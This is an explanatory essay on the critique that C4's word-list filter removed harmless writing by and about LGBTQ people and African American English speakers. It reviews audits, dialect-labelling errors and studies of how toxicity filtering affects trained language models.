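# The critique that blocklist filtering of AI training data erases marginalized language and identities

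## The word list that filtered C4, and the first objection to it

Blocklist filtering removes from a language model's training data any web page that contains a word on a fixed list, the blocklist. Developers use it to keep out pornography, slurs and abuse. Since 2021, AI ethics scholars and other language researchers have objected that it also removes a good deal of harmless writing by and about marginalized groups, especially LGBTQ people and speakers of African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. Most of the dispute concerns one dataset, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), and one list of about 400 words.

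A language model learns language in general by predicting words in a very large body of text, its pretraining corpus, before developers adapt it to particular tasks. Most pretraining corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, built C4 at Google from the archive's April 2019 snapshot. The archive was then producing about 20 terabytes of text a month, most of it menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish. They wanted ordinary English prose, and they classed offensive language with placeholder text and source code as content "unlikely to be helpful" for the tasks they had in mind.

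That is a rather thin reason for removing it. A better one is that a model that learns by imitating its corpus can learn to imitate the hate speech and sexually explicit material in it. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) found a significant amount of such material in Common Crawl, even after filtering.

### A list made for a search box

Raffel and colleagues filtered C4 with a blocklist that the stock-image company Shutterstock had put online, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012). Shutterstock used the list to filter suggestions from its autocomplete and recommendation systems, and chose words by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It called the choice subjective, said that the answer varied with culture and language, and invited readers to add words.

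This test is sensible for a search box, because a customer can still type "sex" if the box never suggests it. In a training pipeline, the same entry excludes any page containing the word from the model's training data.

Orr's *9 Ways To See A Dataset* (2023) reports an interview in which one of C4's creators explained why the team used a ready-made list. The creator described a team of nine engineers with no "dataset person". Google's lawyers would not let them release an exclusion list of the company's own. The engineers were also reluctant to decide what counted as good web content, and a public list let them leave that judgement to its makers. The creator called it "the best bad option" and described the loss of text about marginalized people as "somewhat expected but not intended". This is one person's recollection three years later, but it fits the published record, which mentions the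 list in a single line among the cleaning rules.

### What counts as a match

According to that line, the team removed any page containing any word on the list, but the code is more specific. The cleaning script is preserved in the change log for the *Dataset Card for C4* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models. The script goes through a page line by line. It first discards lines that do not end in closing punctuation, have too few words, or mention Javascript or a cookie policy. It then tests each remaining line against a single pattern that matches any entry on the list with a character other than a lower-case a to z on both sides. It drops the whole page at the first match.

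Either a space or a hyphen can mark the edge of a listed word. "Sex" is on the list, so "same-sex marriage" is a match, and if a court report uses the phrase once, the filter removes the whole page. "Essex" doesn't match, because "sex" comes right after another letter. The result doesn't depend on what the word means in its sentence, who wrote it, or how often it occurs.

The pattern also misses some listed words. It needs a character in front of the word, so it misses one that opens a line. It never tests a headline without a full stop, however obscene, and it misses inflected forms unless the list has them as separate entries. These gaps may account for some of the more than 72,000 instances of "swastika", a listed word, that the Washington Post found in C4, as Orr recounts. Improvements to the list would not have helped anyone who rebuilt the corpus, because the companion script from Hugging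 Face downloads one frozen version of it.

### Long pages and single words

Because one listed word is enough to remove a page, the filter is more likely to remove long pages than short ones. Suppose that each word on a page has the same small chance *p* of being a listed word, independently of the others. A page of *n* words then passes the filter with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the filter removes about 4% of 427-word pages, 13% of 1,400-word pages and 39% of 5,000-word pages.

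Treating the words as independent is a simplification. Listed words cluster, and an erotic story may have hundreds while a tax guide has none. *p* therefore varies with the subject and with the people writing. If one word in 200 is a match in a 427-word article on same-sex marriage, the same formula gives the article about a 12% chance of surviving, compared with 96% for the ordinary page above. Critics of the list are in effect claiming that *p* is higher in the harmless writing of some groups than in that of others.

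The filter's effect on C4 as a whole is documented, because Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published the corpus both with and without the word list applied. They counted tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks).

| | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 without the list | 395 million | 198 billion | about 501 |
| C4 with the list | 365 million | 156 billion | about 427 |
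| Difference | 30 million | 42 billion | about 1,400 |

The word list removed 7.6% of the documents that had passed the other cleaning rules, but 21% of the tokens. (Hugging Face gives exact document counts of 393.8 and 365.2 million, which would make it 7.3% of documents and an average of about 1,470 tokens per removed page.) The other rules removed far more, cutting the snapshot's English text from 1.4 trillion tokens to 198 billion, but the word list was the only rule aimed at offensive content.

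The lost pages were longer than average, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the filter picked out a special kind of writing. If each word has a small chance *p* of triggering the filter, a page of *n* words has roughly an *np* chance of removal, so the lost pages resemble a sample of all pages weighted by length. The average length in such a sample is *m*(1 + *c*²), where *m* is the average for all pages and *c* is the standard deviation of page length divided by that average. With *m* at 501, a *c* of about 1.34 is enough to give 1,400. That spread would be unremarkable on the web, where a product blurb and a book chapter each count as one page. Length alone could therefore explain the gap, and the totals don't show whose writing was removed.

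### The objection

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whose writing the word list removed. They gave the question only a few sentences in a much broader paper on the risks of ever larger language models, as part of an argument that a huge corpus is not necessarily a diverse one. Internet access is uneven, harassment drives some people off the large sites, and crawlers are less likely to find small sites that few others link to, such as the blogs on which some older adults write about ageism. Filtering then narrows the selection further.

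Bender and colleagues discussed two filters. One was the quality filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3, a model that kept pages resembling text OpenAI considered good, namely Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Nobody had measured what else that filter removed. The other was C4's word list. They found that its words were overwhelmingly related to sex, with a handful of racial slurs and some white supremacist terms, such as "swastika" and "white power". They granted that the list might well remove pornography and certain kinds of hate speech. But it also contains "twink", gay slang for a slim, young-looking man, and they wrote that suppressing such words would "undoubtedly" weaken the influence of online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people.

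A footnote credits this observation to William Agnew. In his doctoral dissertation, *AI Ethics and Critique for Robotics*, Agnew (2023) describes his work as a co-founder of Queer in AI, a community of LGBTQ people in the field. He also co-authored the audit by Dodge and colleagues, which tested the prediction.

The argument also concerns what a model learns from the remaining text. Members of many groups have reclaimed slurs, using them among themselves without hostile meaning. Bender and colleagues argued that if a filter deletes the pages where they do so, the corpus lacks text that reclaims the words and describes marginalized identities positively. The model still learns about these groups from other people's descriptions. To show how much the surrounding text matters, the same paper cites research on BERT, an earlier Google model, which associated phrases about disabled people with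 more negative words. The researchers had found that texts about mental illness disproportionately discussed gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction. This is evidence that a model's associations reflect its training text, but not that a word list makes them worse.

Allocational harm means that a group is denied a benefit or a resource, such as a tool that works for it. Representational harm means that a group is demeaned, stereotyped or made invisible. Dodge and colleagues called the exclusion from C4 an allocational harm, arguing that models would perform poorly on text from and about the excluded groups, who would then get less out of machine translation or search. The worry about positive self-description is closer to representational harm. A critic who claims allocational harm has to show that a filtered model handles a group's language worse, while a claim of representational harm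 requires evidence that the model portrays the group worse.

Bender and colleagues predicted the filter's effects from reading the list and did not test the prediction by counting pages. I think the first step of their prediction is sound, since if "twink" is on the list, most pages that use the word will be removed. The second step, about the text that remains, is less certain. The filter deletes pages that use slurs as insults as readily as pages that reclaim them, so the remaining text could be more or less hostile than the original, and reading the list can't settle which.

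The paper recommended that developers decide what to put into a corpus from the start instead of cleaning it up afterwards. They should seek out communities that the internet underrepresents, and collect only as much data as they can document within a budget set at the start. Otherwise they end up with what the paper calls documentation debt, a dataset that has no adequate description and is already too large to describe. This approach limits how large a dataset can be. Reading C4's 365 million pages at a minute each would take about 3,000 working years. A team could save much of that time by choosing whole sites instead of single pages, but it would then have to make exactly the judgements about good content that C4's engineers wanted to avoid.

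### Reading a slur and writing one

One reply to the point about reclaimed slurs is that a language model should not use them. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues took this position in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), a DeepMind study of methods for making models produce less toxic text. Their instructions to the people rating the text did not remind them that African Americans reclaim offensive terms and use them safely. They defended this omission by saying that the raters were judging a model's writing, not a person's. Since language models "do not have an identity", the researchers did not think it safe for generated text to include reclaimed terms, though they allowed that this would be the wrong approach for some applications.

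This view seems reasonable to me for a model's output. A reclaimed slur is harmless largely because of who says it, and a model is not a member of the group. But a system that translates a gay man's messages, searches a forum for him or decides whether his post breaks the rules has to understand words that it should perhaps never use unprompted, so it does not follow that the model should never have read them. Welbl and colleagues did not claim otherwise, and they noted in a footnote that C4's keyword filter also excludes non-toxic uses of the listed terms and that this may affect what the resulting models can cover.

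The same study found that a model trained on less toxic text produces less toxic output, so a developer with no other control over output has some reason to remove toxic pages from the training data. This supports using a word list only to the extent that the listed words identify those pages.

In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Yoav Goldberg (2021) accused Bender and colleagues of assuming that a model should reflect the world as they think it ought to be. He thought it at least as defensible for a model to reflect language as people use it. He argued that slurs are part of language, and that a model trained without them could not recognise toxic text.

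Goldberg meant this as an objection to the paper, but the paper also favors keeping text that contains slurs in the corpus. Several readers replied that he had misread it, and that the section he attacked describes risks without prescribing anything. Goldberg added a note accepting that it could be read that way. A commenter who signed as Mark raised a more awkward point for him, that web text is not a natural sample of language use. If so, "language as people use it" does not settle what belongs in a corpus, because removing the word list only restores whatever mix of people's writing the crawler happened to find.

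## What the list removed from C4

C4 exists in versions with and without the word-list filter, so researchers can inspect the roughly 30 million pages that only the list removed. Dodge and colleagues compared the two versions by topic, identities mentioned and variety of English.

### Topics of the removed pages

"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" (Dodge et al., 2021) examined a random sample of 100,000 removed pages. A clustering algorithm sorted them into 50 groups by vocabulary, giving more weight to words that were frequent on a page but rare elsewhere. Sixteen groups, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

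The other 69% included groups of hate speech, for which the paper gives no percentage. The grouping is also coarse. A "largely sexual" group can include pages that aren't sexual, and a frank page of sex education could easily be grouped with pornography. Even so, the list clearly removed many pages on innocuous subjects, as expected of a filter that drops a page for a single listed word.

### Pages that mention an identity

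To find out which groups the removed pages mentioned, Dodge and colleagues wrote 22 search patterns for words such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "white". For each pattern they calculated its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with removal, a measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI = log [ P(mention, removed) / (P(mention) × P(removed)) ]

The numerator is the share of all pages that both mention the group and get removed by the filter. The denominator is what that share would be if mentioning the group and being removed were unrelated. If they are unrelated, the PMI is zero.

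In an invented corpus of 10,000 pages, the filter removes 800 pages, including 40 of the 100 that mention some group. The numerator of the fraction is then 0.004, and the denominator is 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.0008. The ratio is 5, because the filter removes 40% of the pages that mention the group and 8% of pages overall. The PMI is the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.6.

In C4, "lesbian" scored highest, followed by "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual". The lowest scores went to "European", "white", "straight", "Christian" and "black". The paper shows these PMI scores only in a chart, on a scale from 0 to 2.5, and doesn't give the base of the logarithm. A PMI of 2 means that removal is 7.4 times as likely as average with natural logarithms, but only 4 times with base 2. Since the list removed 7.6% of all pages, it would have removed 56% of the pages containing the word if the logarithm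 is natural, or 30% if it is base 2.

The order is therefore more informative than the scores, though it has some oddities. "Heterosexual" ranks above "homosexual", which suggests that the list catches talk about sexuality in general. "White", "black" and "straight" also have everyday meanings, so many pages that contain them have nothing to do with identity. Even an unrelated word would probably score somewhat above zero, because pages that contain any given word tend to be longer than average, and longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

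Dodge and colleagues also read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They classed 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages as non-offensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the pages were therefore the kind C4's makers wanted to remove. The sample is small. If it was 50 pages for each word, as the percentages suggest, the 95% confidence intervals are about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay".

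This is compatible with the finding that only 31% of removed pages fell into sexual groups, because the two figures describe different sets of pages. The 31% is a share of everything the list removed, including the pages on gaming and infant care. The hand check covered only removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay". Pornographic sites use both words as category labels, so pornography makes up far more of that set. The hand check also counted offensive pages along with sexual ones.

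The high PMI for "lesbian" thus partly reflects the word's use in pornography, and it would be high even if the filter never made a mistake. The critics' case depends instead on the filter's removal rate for harmless pages that mention a group. The paper doesn't report this rate, but it can be roughly estimated. Suppose the list removed 30% of pages mentioning "gay", and every page it kept was harmless. Of 100 such pages, it removed 30, of which 36%, or about 11, were harmless, and it kept 70. It therefore removed about 11 of 81 harmless pages, or about 13%. The same assumptions give about 9% for "lesbian". For C4 as a whole, the figure is about 5% if all the removed pages outside the sexual groups were harmless and none inside them were. On these assumptions, the filter removed a larger share of harmless pages about gay people than of other harmless pages, but the difference is much smaller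 than the PMI scores suggest.

"Transgender" was only in the middle of the 2021 ranking. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested the same list on sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among the sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the list matched 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (non-transgender) people.

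### Removal by dialect

A page that mentions a group is not necessarily written by a member of that group. Dodge and colleagues thought it infeasible and ethically questionable to guess the identity of each page's author, so they looked at dialect instead. They used a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built from 59.2 million tweets in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016).

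Each tweet carried a location, which Blodgett and colleagues matched to a census area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. For each user, they averaged the racial and ethnic makeup of the areas the tweets came from. Their model has four lists of word probabilities, one each for African American, white, Hispanic and Asian populations. It treats each word in a tweet as drawn from one of these lists, with initial odds based on the makeup of the user's neighborhoods. As the fitting procedure repeatedly reassigns words, those typical of African American neighborhoods become concentrated in one list. The model can then estimate how much of a new text comes from each list.

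This works well on tweets. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", and the model associated 30 of them with the African American list. The habitual "be" of AAE, as in "I be tripping", was 12 times as common among users the model classed as African American-aligned as among those it classed as white-aligned.

Dodge and colleagues ran the model on C4 and gave each page the label with the highest probability. The list had removed 42% of the pages labelled AAE and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, against 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned and 7.2% of the rest. Of the pages that survived, 97.8% were White-aligned and 0.07% were AAE. (The four removal rates average about 6.3%, somewhat less than the 7.6% for the corpus as a whole, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

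Page length is unlikely to explain a gap this large. If pages are equally long and listed words occur independently, those words would have to be about 8.5 times as frequent to raise the removal rate from 6.2% to 42%. In another web corpus, RedPajama-v2, pages that the model confidently labelled AAE were about a third shorter than White-aligned ones, and shorter pages should be less likely to be removed.

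Dodge and colleagues concluded that developers should not use blocklists to build datasets from the web. They argued that hateful writing may contain no listed words, and that whether a listed word is offensive depends on the speaker and the setting. They expected the filter to worsen racial inequality based on language and the stigma attached to LGBTQ people, in addition to the poorer service they predicted for the excluded groups. They inferred these harms from the contents of the corpus and did not test them by training models with and without the list. They did note that T5, the model Google trained on C4, has no vocabulary entry for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex", because its English vocabulary also came from the filtered text.

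### Errors in the dialect labels

The 32% figure for Hispanic-aligned English is the least reliable of the results. Blodgett and colleagues were unsure what their model had learned about Hispanic- and Asian-aligned language. The Asian word list was full of foreign words, and its use correlated only weakly (0.29) with the Asian share of users' neighborhoods, compared with 0.83 or more for the other three lists. When they assembled tweets for further study, they left out users with more than 5% of their language in the Hispanic and Asian categories.

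The AAE label has a different problem, because the model labels text by its individual words, and some of the words it associates with AAE are also on the blocklist. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, used the model to divide tweets by dialect, and found one reclaimed slur, which is also on C4's list, in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. A page that contains the slur is more likely to get the AAE label and almost certain to be removed, which raises the removal rate for AAE. Part of that rate reflects a real disparity, since banning a word most affects the people who use it most. But some pages may have been labelled AAE only because they contained the word that got them removed. Dodge and colleagues could have separated the two effects by hiding the listed words before labelling the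 pages, but they don't report doing so.

### What native speakers found

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with the same model in *Data Caricatures*. They found 447,032 AAE pages in C4 without the list and 280,604 with it, a drop of 37%, fairly close to the earlier 42%. They also asked AAE speakers to read the pages, which the first audit had not done. Three native speakers with a background in linguistics or computational linguistics judged 1,054 texts and agreed well on whether a text had features of AAE.

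| Model's probability that the page is AAE | Pages in C4 | Share in which judges found AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

More than half of the pages in every band were not recognisably AAE, and the model's accuracy fell as its confidence rose. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. A model that weighs only single words can easily score a list of rappers' names higher for AAE than a paragraph by an AAE speaker, because the paragraph also contains many ordinary English words.

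The five bands contain only about 60,000 of the pages counted as AAE. For the rest, which are the large majority, the model gave AAE a probability below one half, but higher than any of the three alternatives. The judges read none of those pages, so nobody knows how many are really AAE.

These errors make the size of the loss uncertain, but they don't account for it. Mislabelled pages would have inflated the removal rate only if the list removed them more often than real AAE. The judges found AAE more often in the removed pages than in the kept ones, which suggests the opposite. Deas and colleagues also ran a program that detects 17 grammatical constructions of AAE, and all 17 were less frequent after filtering. The construction it found most often before filtering, the omission of "is" or "are" as in "he running", was far less common afterwards. This is better evidence than the dialect label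 because the program detects grammar rather than particular offensive words, though its makers did not design it for web text.

### The AAE that remained

Many of the surviving pages are poor examples of the dialect. Among kept pages with AAE features, the judges thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not look like human writing. Others were marketing from company accounts ("Ball out by clicking the link below") or forum posts that exaggerated the dialect. The model also mislabelled a passage of Hawaiian Creole as AAE. About 12% of the kept pages that it labelled AAE shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, compared with nearly 15% before filtering. Lyrics are a real part of Black culture, but they differ from everyday speech, and the training data doesn't label them as lyrics.

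The judges found that 24.5% of the AAE texts left in C4 reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% were inappropriate for a language model to produce. Both shares were higher before filtering, so the list did remove some text that demeaned AAE speakers and seems, if anything, to have made the remaining AAE text slightly less demeaning. Bender and colleagues had predicted that filtering would leave a corpus short of positive descriptions of marginalized groups. The evidence is thin, however, because the judges agreed about stereotypes no more often than chance.

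### How much AAE there was to remove

The list cut AAE from about 0.11% of C4, or one page in roughly 880, to just under 0.08%. Without the list, C4 would have had about 166,000 more AAE pages, many of them mislabelled, in a total of 395 million. To raise AAE to even 1% of the corpus, Google would have needed about nine times as many AAE pages as the crawl had left after the other cleaning rules. RedPajama-v2, which applies relatively little filtering, is only about 0.18% AAE.

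Some of the shortfall may come from those other rules. C4 keeps a page only if a language detector gives it at least a 99% probability of being English. Blogs and forum posts in AAE could fail that test. Blodgett and colleagues found that a different detector classed 13.2% of African American-aligned tweets as non-English, against 7.6% of white-aligned ones. Nearly all of the rejected tweets they checked were in English. C4's detector ran before the list was applied, so any pages it removed are not part of the 37%.

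But the web itself is probably the main limit on how much AAE C4 contains. AAE is mainly spoken, and transcripts of everyday conversation are scarce online. When Deas and colleagues compared the addresses of C4's AAE pages with a directory of 99,015 popular websites, only 5% matched, and most of those were entertainment sites whose content included lyrics. They suggest that the choice of sources may affect how well AAE is represented more than filtering does, and the figures for C4 support this. Dropping the list would multiply the number of AAE pages by at most 1.6, whereas a developer who collected interviews, oral histories or community forums with the speakers' consent could add kinds of AAE that a general crawl hardly contains.

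## What toxicity filtering does to a trained model

Dodge and colleagues predicted that language models would serve people worse if text by or about them was removed from the training data. Two studies from 2021 tested versions of that prediction, using toxicity classifiers instead of the word list. These classifiers are models that score how likely people are to find a text rude or abusive. The studies measured how well the resulting language models predicted text by or about different groups.

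The measure is loss or perplexity. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over a text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Higher is worse for both, and adding 0.7 to the loss roughly doubles the perplexity.

### Detoxifying GPT-2

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, took GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and tried four ways of making it less toxic:

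- DAPT continues the model's training on non-toxic text.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to nudge the model's internal state as it writes.
- GeDi combines GPT-2's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text.
- Output filtering generates ten continuations and returns the one a classifier scores as least toxic.

All four relied on the same collection of online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic.

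The test texts were harmless tweets in White-aligned English, versions of the same tweets in African American English, and 1,000 harmless tweets with identity mentions such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity mentions. Loss per token rose about twice as much on the tweets with identity mentions (1.46 against 0.74).

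With GeDi off, GPT-2's perplexity on AAE was about three times its perplexity on White-aligned English. At the strongest GeDi setting in that test, it was almost 400 times as high. That ratio is a poor guide to what a sensible developer would have released, because GeDi's default strength gave nearly infinite perplexities, and Xu and colleagues used a strength a hundred times lower for their main comparison. The trend is more informative, since the gap between the dialects widened with stronger detoxification under every method they measured this way.

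They also had crowdworkers compare continuations from the detoxified models with those from plain GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect and three raters per example. The raters found all four methods less toxic than GPT-2, but they found every method except DAPT less fluent, and more than 80% judged GeDi worse at staying on topic. Quality was lower still on AAE prompts, where raters preferred GeDi's continuation for topicality half as often as on White-aligned prompts.

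Some of the damage occurred because the methods were trained on comments but tested on tweets, as Xu and colleagues acknowledged. The paired tweets also don't isolate grammar. In one published pair, the White-aligned version has "guy" where the AAE version has a reclaimed slur, so a method that avoids that slur will do worse on the AAE version regardless of what it has learned about the dialect. But a system that can't follow a sentence because it contains such a word still serves the writer poorly.

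### Why the labels are biased

Xu and colleagues traced the disparity to the labelled comments, drawing on *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* by Sap and colleagues (2019) and *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* by Dixon and colleagues (2018). Crowdworkers who don't know AAE often mislabel it as toxic. Words for marginalized groups, such as "gay", are overrepresented in comments that are correctly labelled toxic, because people direct much of their abuse at these groups. A classifier trained on this data can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

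Every method that depends on the labels inherits the error. DAPT filters out AAE along with the abuse, and a classifier used to steer generation steers it away from mentions of gay people as well as from insults. When Welbl and colleagues ran Perspective API, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, on tweets, it scored 27.9% of those in AAE above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 15.4% of those in White-aligned English.

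A blocklist doesn't use labelled comments, so this cause doesn't apply to C4's list. But both kinds of filter remove harmless text more often when it comes from or concerns certain groups, and Xu and colleagues showed that this can make a model worse.

### Filtering C4 before training

Three of the four methods did not change GPT-2's training, and the fourth, DAPT, only added more. Welbl and colleagues tested something closer to what the critics describe. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on C4, after using Perspective API to remove every page that scored above a toxicity threshold.

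| Threshold | Pages kept | Toxic output, harmless prompts | Toxic output, toxic prompts | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0.44 | 0.87 | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 | 34.9% |

The toxicity columns give the chance that at least one of 25 short continuations scores above 0.5. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

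Filtering made the models' text much less toxic, and human raters confirmed that it was less toxic. The mildest filter achieved well over half of the total reduction on harmless prompts and lowered the LAMBADA score by only 1.6 points, while the strictest lowered it by 15.2 points.

That downside is less surprising given how low the thresholds are. Perspective's scores are meant as probabilities, so a page that scores 0.05 has an estimated 95% chance of being harmless. Content moderators would normally use a threshold of 0.7 to 0.9. Only 0.6% of C4's pages score 0.5 or more, but the strictest filter discarded 78% of the corpus.

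At that threshold, overall loss rose to about the level of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of the filtered model's size. Loss rose by 0.9 per token on the most toxic test pages, which is desirable, but it also rose by 0.17 on the least toxic. Some of this increase may be due to the smaller corpus. Welbl and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting, but they had no comparison model trained on a random 22% of C4, which would have isolated the effect of corpus size.

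Filtering also raised the model's loss unevenly. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well (a loss of 3.414 and 3.412), but after filtering, the loss rose more for the women. Among four American ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss on AAE tweets started higher than on White-aligned ones (5.53 against 4.77) and also rose more. A smaller corpus might explain why loss rose overall, but it doesn't obviously explain why it rose more for text about women than for text about men in the same profession.

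The models' output looked better than these figures suggest. Raters judged 98% of the unfiltered model's continuations comprehensible and 97% of the most heavily filtered model's, and grammar and consistency hardly changed. Raters also found similar levels of toxicity after prompts in either dialect. With filtering, the average toxicity rating fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for AAE prompts and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned ones, with 100 samples in each group and standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04. But Perspective scored output after AAE prompts as more toxic, both before and after filtering. The raters' toxicity ratings are good evidence that filtering made the models less abusive towards AAE speakers as well as others. The evidence that the models still served AAE speakers well is weaker, because the quality ratings came from general web prompts and not from AAE.

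Perspective also became less reliable as the models improved. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's outputs that Perspective flagged as toxic, and in 30.2% of those from the most heavily filtered model. One of the researchers read 50 such outputs and considered 32% harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear. A developer who filtered until the toxicity score reached zero would remove a good deal of harmless text about gay people.

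### What a small loss gap can hide

Filtering a model's output reduced toxicity further than filtering its training data. Welbl and colleagues had the unfiltered model write up to four continuations and used a separate classifier to reject toxic ones. The chance of toxic output on harmless prompts dropped to 0.05, compared with 0.17 for the strictest training filter. The estimated increase in loss was small (at most 0.13 per token) and similar for every group.

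This looks like a fair and nearly free solution, but Welbl and colleagues warned against reading it that way. Suppose that a filter accepts each text *x* the model writes with probability *c*(*x*), which is never below some minimum ε, and tries again after each rejection. If the model gave *x* the probability *p*(*x*), the filtered system gives it

*p*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × *c*(*x*) / *Z*

where *Z* is the average acceptance rate over everything the model writes. *Z* can't exceed 1 and *c*(*x*) can't fall below ε, so *p*′(*x*) is at least ε × *p*(*x*). Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens *n*, the loss per token rises by at most −ln(ε)/*n*.

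For a text of 100 tokens and a minimum acceptance rate of 1%, loss can rise by at most 0.046. A badly biased classifier might reject 99% of texts about female actors and accept everything else. If such texts made up 5% of the model's output, they would fall to about 0.05%. The system would almost stop writing about these women, yet its loss on a 100-token text about them would rise by no more than 0.046, about a quarter of the increase that the strictest training filter caused on C4's least toxic pages. The increase is small because the filter lowers the probability of the whole document once, and loss averages that effect over every token.

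Filtering training data can cause a similar problem. If a model matched the web perfectly and developers trained a second model only on texts that passed the filter, the second model could have the same small loss gap and the same omissions. A large gap is therefore evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out. The limit on the increase in loss doesn't help defend the word list either, because the list is meant to reject every page with a listed word, and the possible increase grows without bound as ε approaches zero.

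### The missing test of the word list

Neither study shows how C4's blocklist affected a model. Xu and colleagues did not use C4, and Welbl and colleagues trained their "unfiltered" model on the version already filtered with the blocklist, so any harm the list did was part of their baseline.

*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) compared small models trained with and without a blocklist. The models had 128 million parameters and were built at the AI company Cohere. On a standard benchmark, the filtered model had a perplexity of 80.4, against 73.1 for the unfiltered one. When the researchers removed all examples containing listed words from the benchmark, the filtered model was still about 10% worse. Filtering had apparently removed something useful for ordinary English besides the listed words. But this was a different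 list, which the team had edited to spare identity words such as "Asian", and the "unfiltered" corpus included C4, which had already been filtered with a blocklist. The researchers did not test the models on African American English or on text about particular groups.

No published study seems to have compared models that differ only in whether C4's word list was applied to their training data, testing them on AAE or on harmless writing by LGBTQ people. Both versions of the corpus have been public since 2021, and the models needn't be large. The closest study is *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), which trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters. It started from C4 without the word list and included the list among the filters it tested. Its evaluations covered question answering, the detection of toxic text, and toxic output in response to prompts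 about gender, race and religion, but not dialect.

For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing slang from LGBTQ communities. They tested one-billion-parameter models trained on 25 different corpora on these sentences and on a benchmark of anti-LGBTQ stereotypes. Models that predicted the slang better tended to show more bias on the benchmark, but the correlation was modest (−0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.67 to 0.07) and could be due to chance.

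If this finding holds up, it complicates the arguments on both sides. Critics expected filtering to cause allocational and representational harm together, but the models that learned more queer language from their training corpora seem to have learned more prejudice too. Veloso and colleagues suspect that much of the relevant web text is hostile or comes from outsiders. They then trained one model further on their own sentences, and it improved on both measures. That would support Bender and colleagues' advice to seek out a community's own writing, but the result is preliminary. The bias score for gay people ranged from 33 to 1 across five learning rates, and the researchers reported the best run.

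The researchers also looked at one corpus, Dolma, to see which of its filters might be responsible for poor predictions. Slang terms with low scores from the quality filter were harder for the model trained on Dolma to predict, but terms whose example sentences had high toxicity scores were not significantly harder. The researchers suggest that quality filters may do more damage to queer slang than toxicity filters do. This is only a correlation, though, and unusual sentences could get low quality scores and be hard to predict even if no filter removed them.

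### The case for filtering before training

People who favor filtering are concerned about the same groups as the critics. They argue that hateful and pornographic text demeans women, LGBTQ people and ethnic minorities, and that a model that imitates it will demean them again. In 2021, Luccioni and Viviano found such text in Common Crawl, and Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe reported pornography, malign stereotypes and ethnic slurs in LAION-400M, a dataset of images and captions drawn from the same archive. On this view, an unfiltered corpus preserves what others say about marginalized people more than it gives them a voice.

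*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) supports this with a control that Welbl and colleagues lacked. The experiment used small models and a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping those sentences significantly reduced the models' measured bias and slightly hurt their performance. Dropping the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance just as much but didn't reduce bias as much. So the drop in bias came from removing toxicity, while performance fell because the models had less text. This favors filters that remove toxic sentences accurately, but it is little support for filters that delete a whole page because of one word.

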